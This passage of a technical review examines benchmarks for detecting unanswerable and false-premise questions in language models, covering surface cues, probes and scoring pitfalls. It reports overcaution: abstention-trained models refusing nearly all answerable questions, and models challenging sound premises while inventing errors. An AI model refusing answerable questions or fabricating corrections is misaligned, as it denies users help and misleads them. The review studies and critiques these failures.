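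The word classifier can only detect wording, and it succeeds on KUQ, so the denominator is high. If the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.90, for example, the odds change by a factor of only 1.06. Kamiński and colleagues likewise write that KUQ "replicates" SelfAware's confound and does not control for it. A useful second dataset would be one where genre does not predict the label.

This problem affects a result from Amayuelas and colleagues, who fine-tuned four Llama 2 models on KUQ and used SelfAware to test whether the skill generalizes beyond the training data. F1 on SelfAware rose for three of the four, most clearly for the 13-billion-parameter base model, which went from 0.36 to 0.69. It fell from 0.66 to 0.62 for the 7-billion-parameter chat model. But a classifier that only counts words also transfers from one dataset to the other, so the gains are weak evidence that the models learned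 the limits of knowledge. On KUQ itself, the base models began to improve after about 256 training questions. This is roughly what one would expect if they were learning a simple cue, but it would also fit if they already had the concept and only needed to learn when to express it.

### Probes, and simply asking the model

On SelfAware, the probes of Kamiński and colleagues reached an AUROC of about 0.995, compared with 0.94 for the TF-IDF word classifier. Out of every 200 pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the word classifier puts 12 in the wrong order and a probe about one. The probes therefore pick up something that TF-IDF misses, although a stronger text-only baseline would probably miss less of it. On SQuAD 2.0, for example, BERT detected cues in the questions that TF-IDF barely picked up.

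As an alternative, Wagner prompted each model with "Can you correctly answer the following question?" before it answered, and used the probability it assigned to "yes" as the score.

| Model | Answerable questions it got right | AUROC when asked | AUROC of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 28% | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30% | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 0.81 | 0.99 |
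| Qwen2.5-14B | 37% | 0.59 | 0.99 |

Only the smallest model sorted the questions as well as the bag of words, scoring 0.88 against 0.87. The other four did worse, and the largest did worst. These models are small by current standards, and Wagner does not claim that the pattern holds for much larger ones.

The probe results are consistent with the models having the information and failing to report it. But the probes are trained on labelled SelfAware questions, while the prompted models are given none, so some of the gap may come from the probes having learned what a SelfAware question looks like. The prompt also asks about something slightly different from the label, and this difference matters a good deal.

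### Removing what word counts can predict

Kamiński and colleagues tested directly whether their probes were reading vocabulary. Their method has three steps.

1. Represent each question by its TF-IDF weights, and learn to predict the model's activations from those weights.
2. Subtract the prediction from the real activations. If h is the activations for a question and ĥ is the prediction, what remains is r = h − ĥ.
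3. Train a new probe on r and test it on other questions.

They learned the prediction from the training questions alone, so it could not be fitted to the test questions. If the original probes had only counted words, the new ones should have scored about 0.5. On SelfAware they scored between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the model.

They also tested the probes on the SelfAware questions that the TF-IDF classifier got wrong. Vocabulary points to the wrong label on those questions, so a probe that relied on the same cues should do worse than chance. The probes' AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99. This result probably comes from the unaltered activations, since it is higher than any AUROC the probes reached after the subtraction.

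Together these results rule out the simplest deflationary explanation, that the probe responds only to which words a question contains. I wouldn't yet conclude that the probe detects unanswerability, because it could still be responding to genre, which involves more than vocabulary.

The SelfAware question "Did we invent math or discover it?" uses common words, several of which could appear in a trivia question about the history of mathematics. Any reader can still tell immediately that it is a philosophical puzzle rather than trivia. A language model can presumably distinguish the two as well, and a probe could use that distinction even if the model doesn't represent whether the question has an answer.

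TF-IDF is also a weak tool for removing surface cues, because it learned from only a few hundred questions. If "2050" appeared among them and "2060" did not, TF-IDF has no information about "2060", while the language model treats both as future dates. The subtraction leaves that kind of information in place. It can also remove too much, because "will" is both a surface cue and a good reason to think that nobody knows the answer yet. Removing everything associated with "will" therefore removes some real understanding. The range of 0.81 to 0.92 is thus neither an upper nor a lower bound on how much information about answerability the probes pick up. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that the subtraction reduces the confound but cannot remove it, and that the field needs a dataset whose two classes use the same words.

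The most interesting evidence that the probes detect more than vocabulary comes from mathematics. Kamiński and colleagues applied their SelfAware probes to SUM, a set of mathematics problems made unanswerable by small edits to answerable ones. The original probes scored close to chance, at 0.46 to 0.57. After the subtraction, the scores rose to between 0.77 and 0.80 on three of the six models. Quora style can't help distinguish nearly identical mathematics problems, so in those three models the vocabulary cues seem to have masked a more general signal. The other three models stayed between 0.53 and 0.63, and nobody has explained the difference. Wagner found a similar partial transfer to questions about invented countries in one model.

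### One label for every model

Suppose someone built a version of SelfAware with no surface cues at all. Seo and colleagues would still object that its labels take no account of the model. What a person needs for the task, they argue, is reading comprehension, and self-knowledge doesn't come into it. (For datasets whose labels do depend on the model, they devised the Approximate Question-side Effect, a measure of how well the question alone predicts the model's errors.)

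Their example, "Do you like to go to the mountains?", is more of a problem for SelfAware than they suggest. A keen hiker can truthfully answer "yes", but SelfAware counts that answer as a mistake because it classes questions of personal preference as having no definite answer.

The best defense of SelfAware is that a chatbot should decline this question because it has no legs and has never been anywhere. Knowing that is a kind of self-knowledge, even if it has nothing to do with how many facts about mountains the model has stored. This seems right, but SelfAware cannot distinguish a model that declines for this reason from one that declines any question that starts with "Do you like". A question such as "Do you understand English?" would separate them, since it has a similar form and a chatbot can answer it.

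There is a more general reply too. If nobody knows whether we are alone in the universe, then no model knows it either, and a label that is the same for every model is exactly what one should expect. Recognizing such questions also takes more than reading comprehension. Someone who has never heard of physics could not say whether physicists have a theory that explains everything. And a chatbot that can recognize them is more useful than one that can't, whatever one calls the ability. (The labels do age. In 2031, people will be able to look up the top performing stock of 2030.)

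This defends only the unanswerable half of the dataset. If nobody knows the answer to a question, the model doesn't either, but the model may also not know an answer that somebody else knows. Yin and colleagues assumed that models plausibly know enough to answer the answerable questions, because Wikipedia can answer them and models train on Wikipedia. Their own results count against this assumption. GPT-4 got 42.64% of the answerable questions right, and text-davinci-001, a GPT-3-era model, got 10.61%. This may be partly because crowdworkers wrote each SQuAD question about a paragraph, which SelfAware leaves out.

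The consequences for the score are odd. Imagine a version of GPT-4 with perfect self-knowledge, which abstains on every question it would get wrong and on no others. It would abstain on all 1,032 unanswerable questions and on 57.36% of the 2,337 answerable ones, which is about 1,340. SelfAware counts those 1,340 as false alarms, so

F1 = 2 × 1,032 / (2 × 1,032 + 1,340) = 60.6%

GPT-4 actually scored 75.5% on this benchmark, about 15 points more than it would have scored with perfect knowledge of its own limits. The exact numbers are uncertain because GPT-4's results rest on a small sample and automatic marking can miss correct answers, but only a large error would change which score is higher.

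The same thing happens when Wagner asks models whether they can answer. A model that said "yes" only to the questions it would get right would have an AUROC of (1 + a)/2, where a is its accuracy on the answerable questions. For the five models in the table, that comes to between 0.64 and 0.71. Qwen2.5-7B's 0.66 is far below a probe's 0.98 but close to the 0.68 it would have gotten with perfect yes-or-no self-knowledge. Gemma's 0.88 is well above its corresponding limit of 0.64. A model that gives graded probabilities can legitimately exceed these limits, since it should be slightly more confident about a hard trivia question than an impossible one. But Gemma gave an average probability of 77% that it could answer an answerable question, and it got only 28% of them right, so it seems to have recognized the type of question while badly overrating its own knowledge.

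Wagner's probes point the same way. Wagner trained a probe to separate unanswerable questions from answerable ones that the model had got right, leaving out the answerable ones it had got wrong. A probe for self-knowledge should have placed these omitted questions near the unanswerable ones, since they are gaps in the model's knowledge. It placed them with the questions the model had got right. The AUROC for telling the gaps from the unanswerable questions was 0.97 to 0.98, and for telling them from the correctly answered ones it was 0.60 to 0.70. There were only 36 to 54 gaps per model, but the pattern was the same in all five models. So the SelfAware probe mostly detects a property of the question, as Seo and colleagues' argument implies. The activations do contain some information about whether the model will answer correctly, and a probe trained to predict this reached 0.80 to 0.88 in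 the larger models, but SelfAware's labels don't separate the questions a model will get right from those it will get wrong.

### Counting refusals on one side only

SelfAware contains both answerable and unanswerable questions, so its results should include a score for each class or one that combines them. Some papers report only how often a model refuses the unanswerable questions.

*Know More, Know Clearer* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of training Qwen2.5-7B to recognize what it doesn't know. Each trained model was told that it could say the answer was unknown. One method, "Know What", fine-tunes the model on labels marking whether answers were correct. The resulting model refused 98.16% of the unanswerable questions but also 97.95% of the answerable ones, so its high refusal rate on unanswerable questions doesn't show that it recognized them.

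The two rates differ by 0.21 points. On a set with equal numbers of both kinds, the model would sort 50.1% of the questions correctly, against 50% for random guessing. Chen and colleagues call this indiscriminate rejection. The fixed-label problem doesn't explain this result, because the untrained Qwen2.5-7B got 35% of the answerable questions right in Wagner's test, so a model that refused only the answerable questions it would get wrong would refuse about 65% of them. Chen and colleagues' figures come from their own version of the method, which they applied to a model they had already trained further, so the method may perform differently elsewhere.

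*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to abstain and to explain what information is missing. For SelfAware, the paper reports only the refusal rate on unanswerable questions. The model refused 91.4% of them, the highest rate in a comparison that included the far larger DeepSeek-V3 (72.1%) and DeepSeek-R1 (63.8%), though the "Know What" model would have refused more than any of them.

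Other results also cast doubt on the ranking. Before Liang and colleagues trained it, their 3-billion-parameter model already refused 82.3%, more than either DeepSeek model. On their own benchmark, Abstain-Test, the untrained model refused answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones (18.8% against 9.4%). It is unlikely to have a good sense of what can't be answered. More likely, SelfAware's questions about preferences and the future trigger stock refusals that chat models learn in training. Amayuelas and colleagues suspected something similar when they found that the chat versions of Llama 2 beat the base versions on KUQ.

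Liang and colleagues' training did greatly improve their model on Abstain-Test, where they report refusals of both answerable and unanswerable questions. The finished model refused 68.1% of the unanswerable questions and 20.4% of the answerable ones. Their experiments there also show that a score based only on unanswerable questions can rise while the model gets worse at answerable ones. When they removed the one-point training penalty for refusing an answerable question, refusals of unanswerable questions rose to 82.4%, but refusals of answerable questions rose to 36.2% and accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 57.2% to 46.1%.

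F1 only partly guards against this. A program that refuses every question in SelfAware catches all 1,032 unanswerable questions but also wrongly refuses 2,337 answerable ones, for an F1 of 46.9%. On KUQ, where the classes are nearly equal, the same program gets 66.6%. GPT-4's F1 on KUQ was 76.2%, less than 10 points higher.

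## FalseQA and CREPE: questions with false premises

KUQ's question "Why is grass purple?" is defective only because grass isn't purple, so false-premise questions should be harder to detect by counting words than questions about the future or the meaning of life. How much harder depends on whether researchers paid people to write the questions or collected ones that people had already asked on forums and search engines.

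### Writing false premises to order

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Won't Get Fooled Again*, took the first route. Their dataset, FalseQA, contains 2,365 pairs of questions, one with a false premise and one without. They began by writing 29 false-premise questions and sorting them into eight types of error. Twenty annotators then wrote more, with random words and example sentences for inspiration. They were asked to balance the types and to use premises that were obviously false.

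| Error type | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Property | How long has the Sun been transparent? | 23.2% |
| Action | How far can a fish walk on the street? | 19.7% |
| Scope | Which villain fought Harry Potter in *A Song of Ice and Fire*? | 19.6% |
| Entity | What's the most common color of human's wings? | 11.3% |
| Event | When did Zuckerberg start Google? | 8.3% |
| Logic | How to sit down while walking? | 6.7% |
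| Causality | Why does drinking more water make you thirstier? | 5.6% |
| Index | What is the 50th largest province in China? | 4.6% |

The annotators then changed each question as little as possible to make its premise true. For example, "List a software that is developed by Edison" became "List a software that is developed by Bill Gates". Hu and colleagues did this so that a model could not simply learn the annotators' style. This pairing removes the most obvious cues in SelfAware, because both versions come from the same writer and are usually about the same thing. They also have nearly the same length. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, tried to separate the two versions in FalseQA's test set by length alone and got an AUROC of 0.526, close to chance.

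Some of the edits are larger. One false-premise question asks where "the tennis match was launched in the 1200s", and its partner asks where the French Open took place in 2021. If annotators often repaired anachronisms by moving them to the present, an early date would predict a false premise. Hu and colleagues also print ten random false-premise questions from the test set, and four of them give something a body part it doesn't have: a spider's shell, the feet of a cane, a clock's ears and a pregnant woman's second belly. The annotators may have picked up this habit from the 29 sample questions, which include ones about the sun's eye and people's feathers. A word such as "ears" would be a cue if annotators usually removed it from the edited version.

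Property, action and entity errors together make up 54% of the false-premise questions. Most of these questions pair a subject with a verb, or a thing with a feature, that doesn't fit it. A bag-of-words classifier can't easily detect the mismatch, because words like "fish" and "walk" are both common in sensible questions. A language model could detect it, because fish often swim in its training text and hardly ever walk.

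It is debatable whether a model is using a surface cue if it rejects a question about fish walking because the pairing is unusual. Text rarely mentions fish walking because fish rarely walk, so the model has in a sense learned the relevant fact. But a model that relied on how odd a question sounds would get other questions wrong. "How far can a mudskipper walk?" sounds just as odd, but mudskippers are fish that do move about on land. "When did Zuckerberg start Google?" sounds normal but has a false premise.

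### Learning from 256 pairs

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned six language models to sort the questions into the two classes. With 256 pairs of training questions, the three largest models passed 70% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Those three were Meta's OPT-2.7B and the 3-billion-parameter and 11-billion-parameter versions of MACAW, a question-answering model. Each doubling of the training data raised accuracy by about the same number of points. With all 1,187 training pairs, the largest MACAW reached 86.6%.

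The FalseQA paper concludes that the models already had the knowledge to reject false premises and that the training only activated it. Its best evidence comes from asking models about the premise directly. GPT-3 answered "Are tigers' eggs bigger than chicken's eggs?" by saying that tiger eggs are larger, but when asked whether tigers lay eggs, it said no. The other models tested mostly did the same, though the test covered only a handful of examples.

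As on KUQ, though, a surface cue could also explain the fast learning. Training a bag-of-words classifier on the same 256 pairs would help check this, but nobody seems to have published a bag-of-words or TF-IDF result for FalseQA. Every classifier in Hu and colleagues' paper is a pretrained language model, which can use both world knowledge and odd phrasing. Du and Hu's length test rules out only length as a cue.

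A smaller experiment gives some support to the prior-knowledge explanation. Hu and colleagues gave text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, only two example pairs in its prompt, and its accuracy was 75.2%. Four questions of about ten words each are too little text for a model to learn which words predict a false premise across the whole dataset. The model must already have had most of what it needed, though that could equally have been a sense of what sounds absurd or knowledge of the facts.

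The same model, when told to label nonsensical questions "tricky" but given no examples, identified 98.5% of the false-premise questions. Its overall accuracy was 53.2%, so it must have labelled only about 8% of the sound questions correctly.

Fine-tuning also made models reject some ordinary questions. After training on all of FalseQA, the largest MACAW called 12.6% of the school science questions in ARC-DA tricky. Hu and colleagues reduced this to 1.4% by mixing 80 ARC-DA questions into the training, and accuracy on FalseQA hardly changed. This is useful in practice, but 80 questions can't have taught the model much science. It may have learned to recognize what a school science question looks like and not to call such questions tricky.

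Logical and causal errors were relatively easy for models to detect, while index errors were hard. A reader can see that sitting down while walking is contradictory without knowing any particular fact, but spotting the error in the question about China's 50th largest province requires knowing roughly how many provinces there are. This pattern could result either from models reacting to odd wording or from their having learned common facts better than rare ones.

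Du and Hu's other result is harder to explain by FalseQA's vocabulary. They looked for directions in models' activations that separate solvable mathematics and programming questions from impossible ones, such as a division by zero, and then applied these directions to FalseQA without further training. The AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.90. Words like "ears" and "wings" can't have shaped a direction found on division by zero, so the higher scores suggest that some models represent something common to both kinds of defect. This common feature could be that the question has no proper answer, or only that the text is strange. Du and Hu also found that one question, about lighting a fire and putting it out at the same time, appeared in both classes, so they had to reword one copy.

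### Finding false premises on Reddit and Google

To find false premises that people had written by accident, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) built *CREPE* from questions on "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Annotators read each question with its most upvoted comment and decided whether the comment identified a false premise. If it did, they wrote down the premise and a correction. Two annotators labelled each question, and others settled disagreements. The dataset has 8,466 labelled questions, 26% of which have a false premise.

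One user asked, "How exactly is current stored in power plants?" The top commenter explained that power plants don't store it, because supply has to match demand from moment to moment. Another user asked how martial artists can punch a cement block without breaking a hand, and a commenter answered that the blocks are weaker than they look. Neither question sounds absurd, and many educated people would accept both premises.

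Yu and colleagues read 50 of the false-premise questions. In 30% of them, the main verb asserts something false, as in the question about power plants. Another 22% assume a false property, and 22% assume a false connection between facts, such as the idea that equal and opposite forces cancel out when they act on different objects. In 14%, the error is in a separate clause.

CREPE takes both classes of question from one forum, which removes the genre difference that separates the classes in SelfAware, but it can still contain cues. A question that begins "If water has to be 100 to become steam, how come..." spells out a chain of reasoning, and each extra step is another possible false premise. Topic may also be a cue, since some parts of physics confuse nearly everyone. These cues would come from how people ask questions, so they might hold outside CREPE, unlike an annotator's habit of writing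 about body parts.

Search engines are another source of false-premise questions. Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021) found in *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* that unverifiable premises explained about 21% of the unanswerable questions in Natural Questions. In 2023 Najoung Kim and three other researchers followed with (QA)², a dataset of real search queries. One of its false-premise queries is "Where was the Titanic built Southampton", although the ship was built in Belfast and only sailed from Southampton. *PreWoMe* (2023), a paper on a method for answering such questions, reports that (QA)² has 32 questions for adapting a system and 570 for testing it. Half the questions in each set have false premises.

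Queries like the one about the Titanic are often fragments, which may carry cues of their own. False premises are also much rarer in ordinary searches than in this evenly split dataset, so somebody had to choose which queries with sound premises to include. Any difference in how they chose the two halves could become an artifact. CREPE's natural mixture avoids this problem, but its classes are uneven.

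### A question-only classifier that knows things

Yu and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, to label CREPE questions from the question alone. They measured its performance with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Always "no false premise" | 42.9 |
| Label of the most similar training question | 54.1 |
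| RoBERTa, question only | 66.9 |
| RoBERTa with passages from Wikipedia | 66.3 |
| Person with web search | 70.9 |
| RoBERTa with the top comment | 75.6 |
| Person with the top comment | 85.1 |

The CREPE paper attributes the question-only score of 66.9 to bias in the distribution of questions. That may be part of the explanation, but the score also reflects what RoBERTa already knew. The evidence against a false premise is a fact about the world, and RoBERTa learned many such facts in pretraining, so it still has them when no passage is provided. The score is therefore not comparable to a question-only score on SQuAD 2.0, where a question is unanswerable because of what its passage lacks, and a classifier without the passage has no access to that evidence. A cleaner test for surface cues needs a classifier that starts with no knowledge of the world.

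The Wikipedia passages did not improve the score, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to the search failing to find the right evidence. This is plausible, because the top comment raised the score by nearly 9 points. So a system that looks things up may score no higher on CREPE than one that doesn't, and readers could not tell from its score alone whether the evidence had helped.

### Labels that people dispute

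A person with web search beats RoBERTa by only 4 points. Yu and colleagues examined 44 of the mistakes that people made without the top comment and found that 43% were due to disagreement about the question itself. For example, one user asked how executives can hold board positions at several large companies. The top comment points out that boards meet only occasionally, but it is unclear whether the user had assumed that directors work there every day.

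In other cases, people disagreed about whether an error was worth correcting. "Why do things look darker when wet?" wrongly assumes that all things do, but the user presumably wanted to know about the ones that do. Another 23% of the mistakes arose because web sources contradicted each other, and 11% because the official label was wrong.

The share of questions found to have false premises depends on labelling decisions. Yu and colleagues note that another team found false premises in only 10% of questions from the same forum, because it left out comments that reject a premise only in part. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) labelled 100 questions that people had asked ChatGPT and found false premises in about 13%.

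Disputed labels also lower the best score that any detector can get. Suppose that a share e of the labels in each class are wrong, at random. A detector whose true AUROC is A will then measure

AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5) × (1 − 2e)

If 15% of the labels were wrong, a perfect detector would score 0.85, and a detector that scored 0.71 would score 0.80 with correct labels. The 15% is an illustration, but it is plausible for CREPE.

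### Wagner's detectors on CREPE

Wagner tested a range of detectors on 500 sound and 500 false-premise questions from CREPE's test set, leaving out any question longer than 300 characters. The test used the same five models as the SelfAware experiment, with 2 to 14 billion parameters.

| Detector (AUROC) | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
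| Bag of words | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Confidence in the answer | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| "Can you answer this?" | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| "Is the premise false?" | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Trained probe | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Mean-difference direction | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Probe trained on SelfAware | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

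Confidence here means the average log-probability the model assigned to the words of its own answer. It was nearly useless for separating questions with false premises from sound ones, because the models answered both with about the same confidence.

Asking the model whether the premise was false worked somewhat better, except for Qwen2.5-3B, which scored below chance. The other four models scored 0.64 to 0.67, a little above the bag of words, even though only the bag of words had seen labelled CREPE questions. These models therefore can't have learned an artifact of CREPE from its labels, but they could still have reacted to something more general, such as a confused tone. They also tended to rate premises as sound even when they were false. Qwen2.5-7B gave an average probability of 93% that the premise was sound when it was, and 84% when it was false.

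The mean-difference directions did best. Each is the average activation for one class minus the average for the other, and a new question's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* builds its directions the same way, from questions with passages, and they also transfer to SelfAware and CREPE. Trained probes probably do worse because they have thousands of weights to set from about 500 training questions, so they fit chance patterns in the sample as well as the signal.

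With about 250 test questions in each class, an AUROC near 0.6 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.05. The mean-difference directions beat the bag of words by 0.15 to 0.19, well outside that margin, and the trained probes beat it by 0.10 to 0.14. Both comparisons somewhat overstate the activations' advantage, because the bag of words was trained on only half of the 1,000 questions.

### Why the scores fell

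From SelfAware to CREPE, the bag-of-words score fell by 0.28 and the probes' scores fell by 0.26 to 0.28. The similar drops suggest that the probes' higher scores on SelfAware came from the wording of its questions. Wagner concludes that most of the separation on SelfAware is specific to that benchmark.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probes had almost reached the maximum on SelfAware and had no room to show a larger advantage. Their advantage also shrank a great deal on CREPE when measured by the share of the bag of words' mistakes they remove. Out of every 100 pairs of one question from each class, the bag of words puts 13 in the wrong order on SelfAware and the probes put 1 to 3, so the probes remove at least three quarters of the mistakes. On CREPE, the bag of words gets 41 wrong and the probes 27 to 31, so the probes remove only a quarter to a third.

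A harder task would explain the fall from 0.98 to about 0.7. Spotting the false premise in the question about power plants requires a particular fact about electricity, which a small model may not have learned. If a model has learned the same misconception as the user, its activations contain no sign of the false premise for a probe to detect. CREPE's disputed labels lower the scores further. The fall therefore doesn't measure the effect of SelfAware's surface cues.

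Probes trained only on SelfAware scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, almost as well as those trained on CREPE itself. This could be because models represent unanswerable and false-premise questions in a similar way, or because the two datasets share vocabulary. Kamiński and colleagues found that even a word classifier transfers from SelfAware to KUQ, but Wagner does not report how a bag-of-words classifier trained on SelfAware does on CREPE. If it scored close to 0.5, shared vocabulary could not explain the transfer.

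### Telling models to challenge the premise

Wagner then tested whether models could use this information. Llama-3.1-8B answered 120 false-premise and 120 sound questions from CREPE under two prompts. The first asked for an answer in a few words, and the model never challenged a premise, perhaps partly because such a short answer left little room for a challenge. The second also told the model to point out any false assumption instead of answering.

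With the instruction, Llama challenged 74% of the false premises. It also challenged 57% of the sound questions, sometimes by inventing an error. In one reply, it denied that Neosporin is an antibiotic, although the ointment contains three antibiotics. Qwen2.5-7B did not distinguish between the two kinds of question, challenging 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions.

On a benchmark that contained only false-premise questions, one added sentence would raise Llama's score from 0% to 74% and Qwen's from 0% to 76%. Qwen would rank slightly above Llama, though a program that challenged three out of four questions at random would do just as well as Qwen. Llama did show some ability to distinguish false premises from true ones, with a gap of 17 points and a margin of error of about 12.

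The gap looks smaller still in ordinary use, where most premises are sound. If a share π of questions have a false premise, and a model challenges a share r of those and a share f of the sound ones, then

share of challenges that are justified = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

If about 25% of questions had false premises, as in CREPE, 30% of Llama's challenges and just under 25% of Qwen's would be correct. At the 13% rate that Wang and colleagues found in questions to ChatGPT, five of every six challenges from Llama would be mistaken.

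A reply can also challenge a false premise but misidentify the error. Wagner used a language-inference model to compare Llama's replies with CREPE's corrections, and only 53% of the explicit challenges to false premises passed this check. Some of the rest were probably good corrections worded differently.

The probes could help the model choose when to challenge a premise. Wagner gave Llama the second prompt only for the 35% of questions that its probe rated most suspicious. Llama then challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. When Wagner picked 35% of questions at random, the figures were 26% and 20%. At a base rate of 25%, half of the probe-guided challenges would be justified. The probe's signal is therefore useful, but it may not reflect knowledge, since a probe that detected a confused style of writing would help too. Choosing the questions with the bag of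 words would have been a stricter comparison than choosing at random.

### Stronger models and two-sided scores

Small, older models like these are a poor guide to what current systems can do. Wang and colleagues included Google's stronger Gemini 3 Flash in a comparison of methods for catching false premises. They also used Gemini to grade the answers from 1 to 5, after checking its grades against those of three graduate students. On (QA)², with no special instructions, Gemini received the top grade on 84% of the false-premise questions and 97% of the sound ones, compared with 29% and 84% for Qwen2.5-7B. Gemini corrected most of the false premises without reporting many errors in sound questions, which neither of Wagner's models managed on CREPE. Some of the difference from Wagner's results will be due to the questions, as (QA)² contains many facts that are easy to look up.

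Gemini did much worse on Cancer-Myth, a set of cancer questions that language models wrote and physicians checked. The figures are the percentages of answers that received the top grade.

| Method, with Gemini 3 Flash | False premise | Sound premise |
|---|---|---|
| Just answer the question | 29 | 100 |
| PreWoMe: list the premises and comment on them first | 87 | 55 |
| First decide whether any premise is false | 92 | 5 |
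| Prompt tuned on false-premise questions only | 97 | 21 |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds | 50 | 96 |

The prompt tuned only on false premises ranks first in one column and next to last in the other. The prompt tuned on both kinds of question handled nearly all of the sound questions correctly but missed about half of those with false premises. When Wang and colleagues weighted the results by their 13% estimate, simply answering the question scored best overall on all four of their datasets.

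*PreWoMe* reports results on only the false-premise half of (QA)². Wang and colleagues tested the method on both halves, again with Gemini. The share of answers with top grades rose from 84% to 89% on false-premise questions and fell from 97% to 92% on sound questions. The gain and the loss are equal, but outside the benchmark there are several sound questions for every one with a false premise.

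## Questions about recent news and invented entities

Correcting the premise that power plants store current requires knowledge of electricity. Two other kinds of question test how a model responds when it has no relevant knowledge. One kind asks for information from after the model's training data ends, such as a price on a particular day. The other asks for an ordinary fact about an invented country, such as its capital city.

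Questions about recent news and invented entities come closer to testing a real knowledge gap than the questions in SelfAware and KUQ do. "How do you describe happiness?", for example, has no agreed answer, regardless of a model's training data. A question about last week's gold price looks like thousands that models answer correctly. The only reason for a model to decline it is that the answer wasn't in its training data, though it may be in a newer model's.

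A question about an invented country has a false premise, and its label is the same for every model. But no fact stored in the model contradicts that premise the way facts about grass contradict the premise of "Why is grass purple?" The model can only detect that it has no record of such a country.

Each design can carry its own surface cue. News questions often mention a date, and invented things may have odd names.

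### A benchmark of search decisions

A chatbot with a search tool should look up recent news instead of abstaining. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested whether five commercial models do this. They drew 200 multiple-choice questions, such as which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees in Delhi on 18 November, from news articles of 17 and 18 November 2025. They believe these dates are later than any of the models' training data. Another 200 questions have textbook answers, such as the name of the treaty that regulates trade in conventional arms. Every question includes the option "Not enough information to answer".

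GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions, and its instructions probably created the cue. Pathirage and Srijomkwan told it to include a day, month or year with any time-dependent fact it extracted for the news questions, and to use no time-sensitive information for the textbook questions. A time cue such as "2025", "November" or "recent" appears in 117 of the news questions (58%) and one of the textbook questions. A program that looked only for these words would sort 316 of the 400 questions (79%) correctly.

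Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored the models' behaviour on the news questions with a Net Awareness Score, which runs from −1 to 1:

score = (aware responses − unaware responses) / number of news questions

When a search tool is available, a response counts as aware if the model searched and then answered correctly. It counts as unaware if the model did not search and either abstained, answered wrongly, or gave the right answer for a reason that a judge model rejected. Other responses, such as those where the model searched but did not find the answer, count as neither. A model that searched on every question would score well, so the search rate on textbook questions is also needed to interpret the score.

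| | GPT-5 mini | Grok 4 Fast | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched: textbook questions | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Searched: news, no time cue | 82% | 77% | 2% |
| Searched: news, time cue | 98% | 99% | 34% |
| Awareness score: no time cue | 0.58 | 0.57 | −0.81 |
| Awareness score: time cue | 0.83 | 0.85 | −0.28 |

The table leaves out Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The code recorded a search for every Gemini response, whether or not the model had searched, and Pathirage and Srijomkwan could not verify the search record for Claude.

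GPT-5 mini and Grok searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions. Mistral searched on only 20% and abstained without searching on 47%. It may have detected that it lacked the answer and still not searched, though it may also just abstain often in general.

### How much the time cue explains

Without a time cue, GPT-5 mini searched 16 points less often and Grok 22 points less often. Their awareness scores fell further, by 25 and 28 points, because a missed search can count against the score twice. The response no longer counts as aware, and it often counts as unaware instead.

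The time cue still can't explain most of the models' behaviour. GPT-5 mini searched on 82% of the news questions without a time cue. If it searched only when a question contained one, that rate would be close to its 1% rate on the textbook questions.

Its awareness score would also be far lower. Suppose it searched on the 117 cued questions and found the answer 84% of the time, as its actual searches did. Suppose it also got 37% of the other 83 right, which is its accuracy on news questions without a search tool. Its score would then be at most

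(98 − 52) / 200 = 0.23

compared with the 0.72 it actually got.

However, the 83 questions classed as uncued are not free of cues, because Pathirage and Srijomkwan identified time cues with a short list of words. One of their sample questions asks when Monster Beverage's share price reached its highest point "in the past year", a phrase with no words on the list. They also compared cued questions with different, uncued ones. Asking the same question with and without its date would be a cleaner test.

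Another possible explanation is the prompt, which for most models included an instruction to search only for current information or for obscure facts they did not know. A model following this instruction should search when a question mentions "November 2025". That may be why Mistral made about 37 of its 39 searches on cued questions. But GPT-5 mini, which never received the instruction because of a fault in the code, also searched more often when there was a cue. OpenAI may have trained it to search for recent events.

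Search rates also depend on the product. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that, given the same 1,000 user prompts, GPT searched the web for 14% of them and Claude for 83%. The two models' knowledge is very unlikely to differ that much, so a decision to search is only a rough sign of a knowledge gap.

### When a date is a good reason to search

A recent date is also evidence that the model lacks the answer. A model whose training data ends in mid-2025 can't have read a market report from November 2025. To recognize this, the model only needs to know roughly when its training data ends. The time cue is misleading only when the date doesn't correspond to a gap in the model's knowledge, as when a question attaches a date to an old fact.

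Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, tested models on 783 questions that refer to a past time and concern facts from before the models' training data ends, such as who ran the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016. Another 288 questions are about the present, mostly about who holds a post now, and their answers had changed since training.

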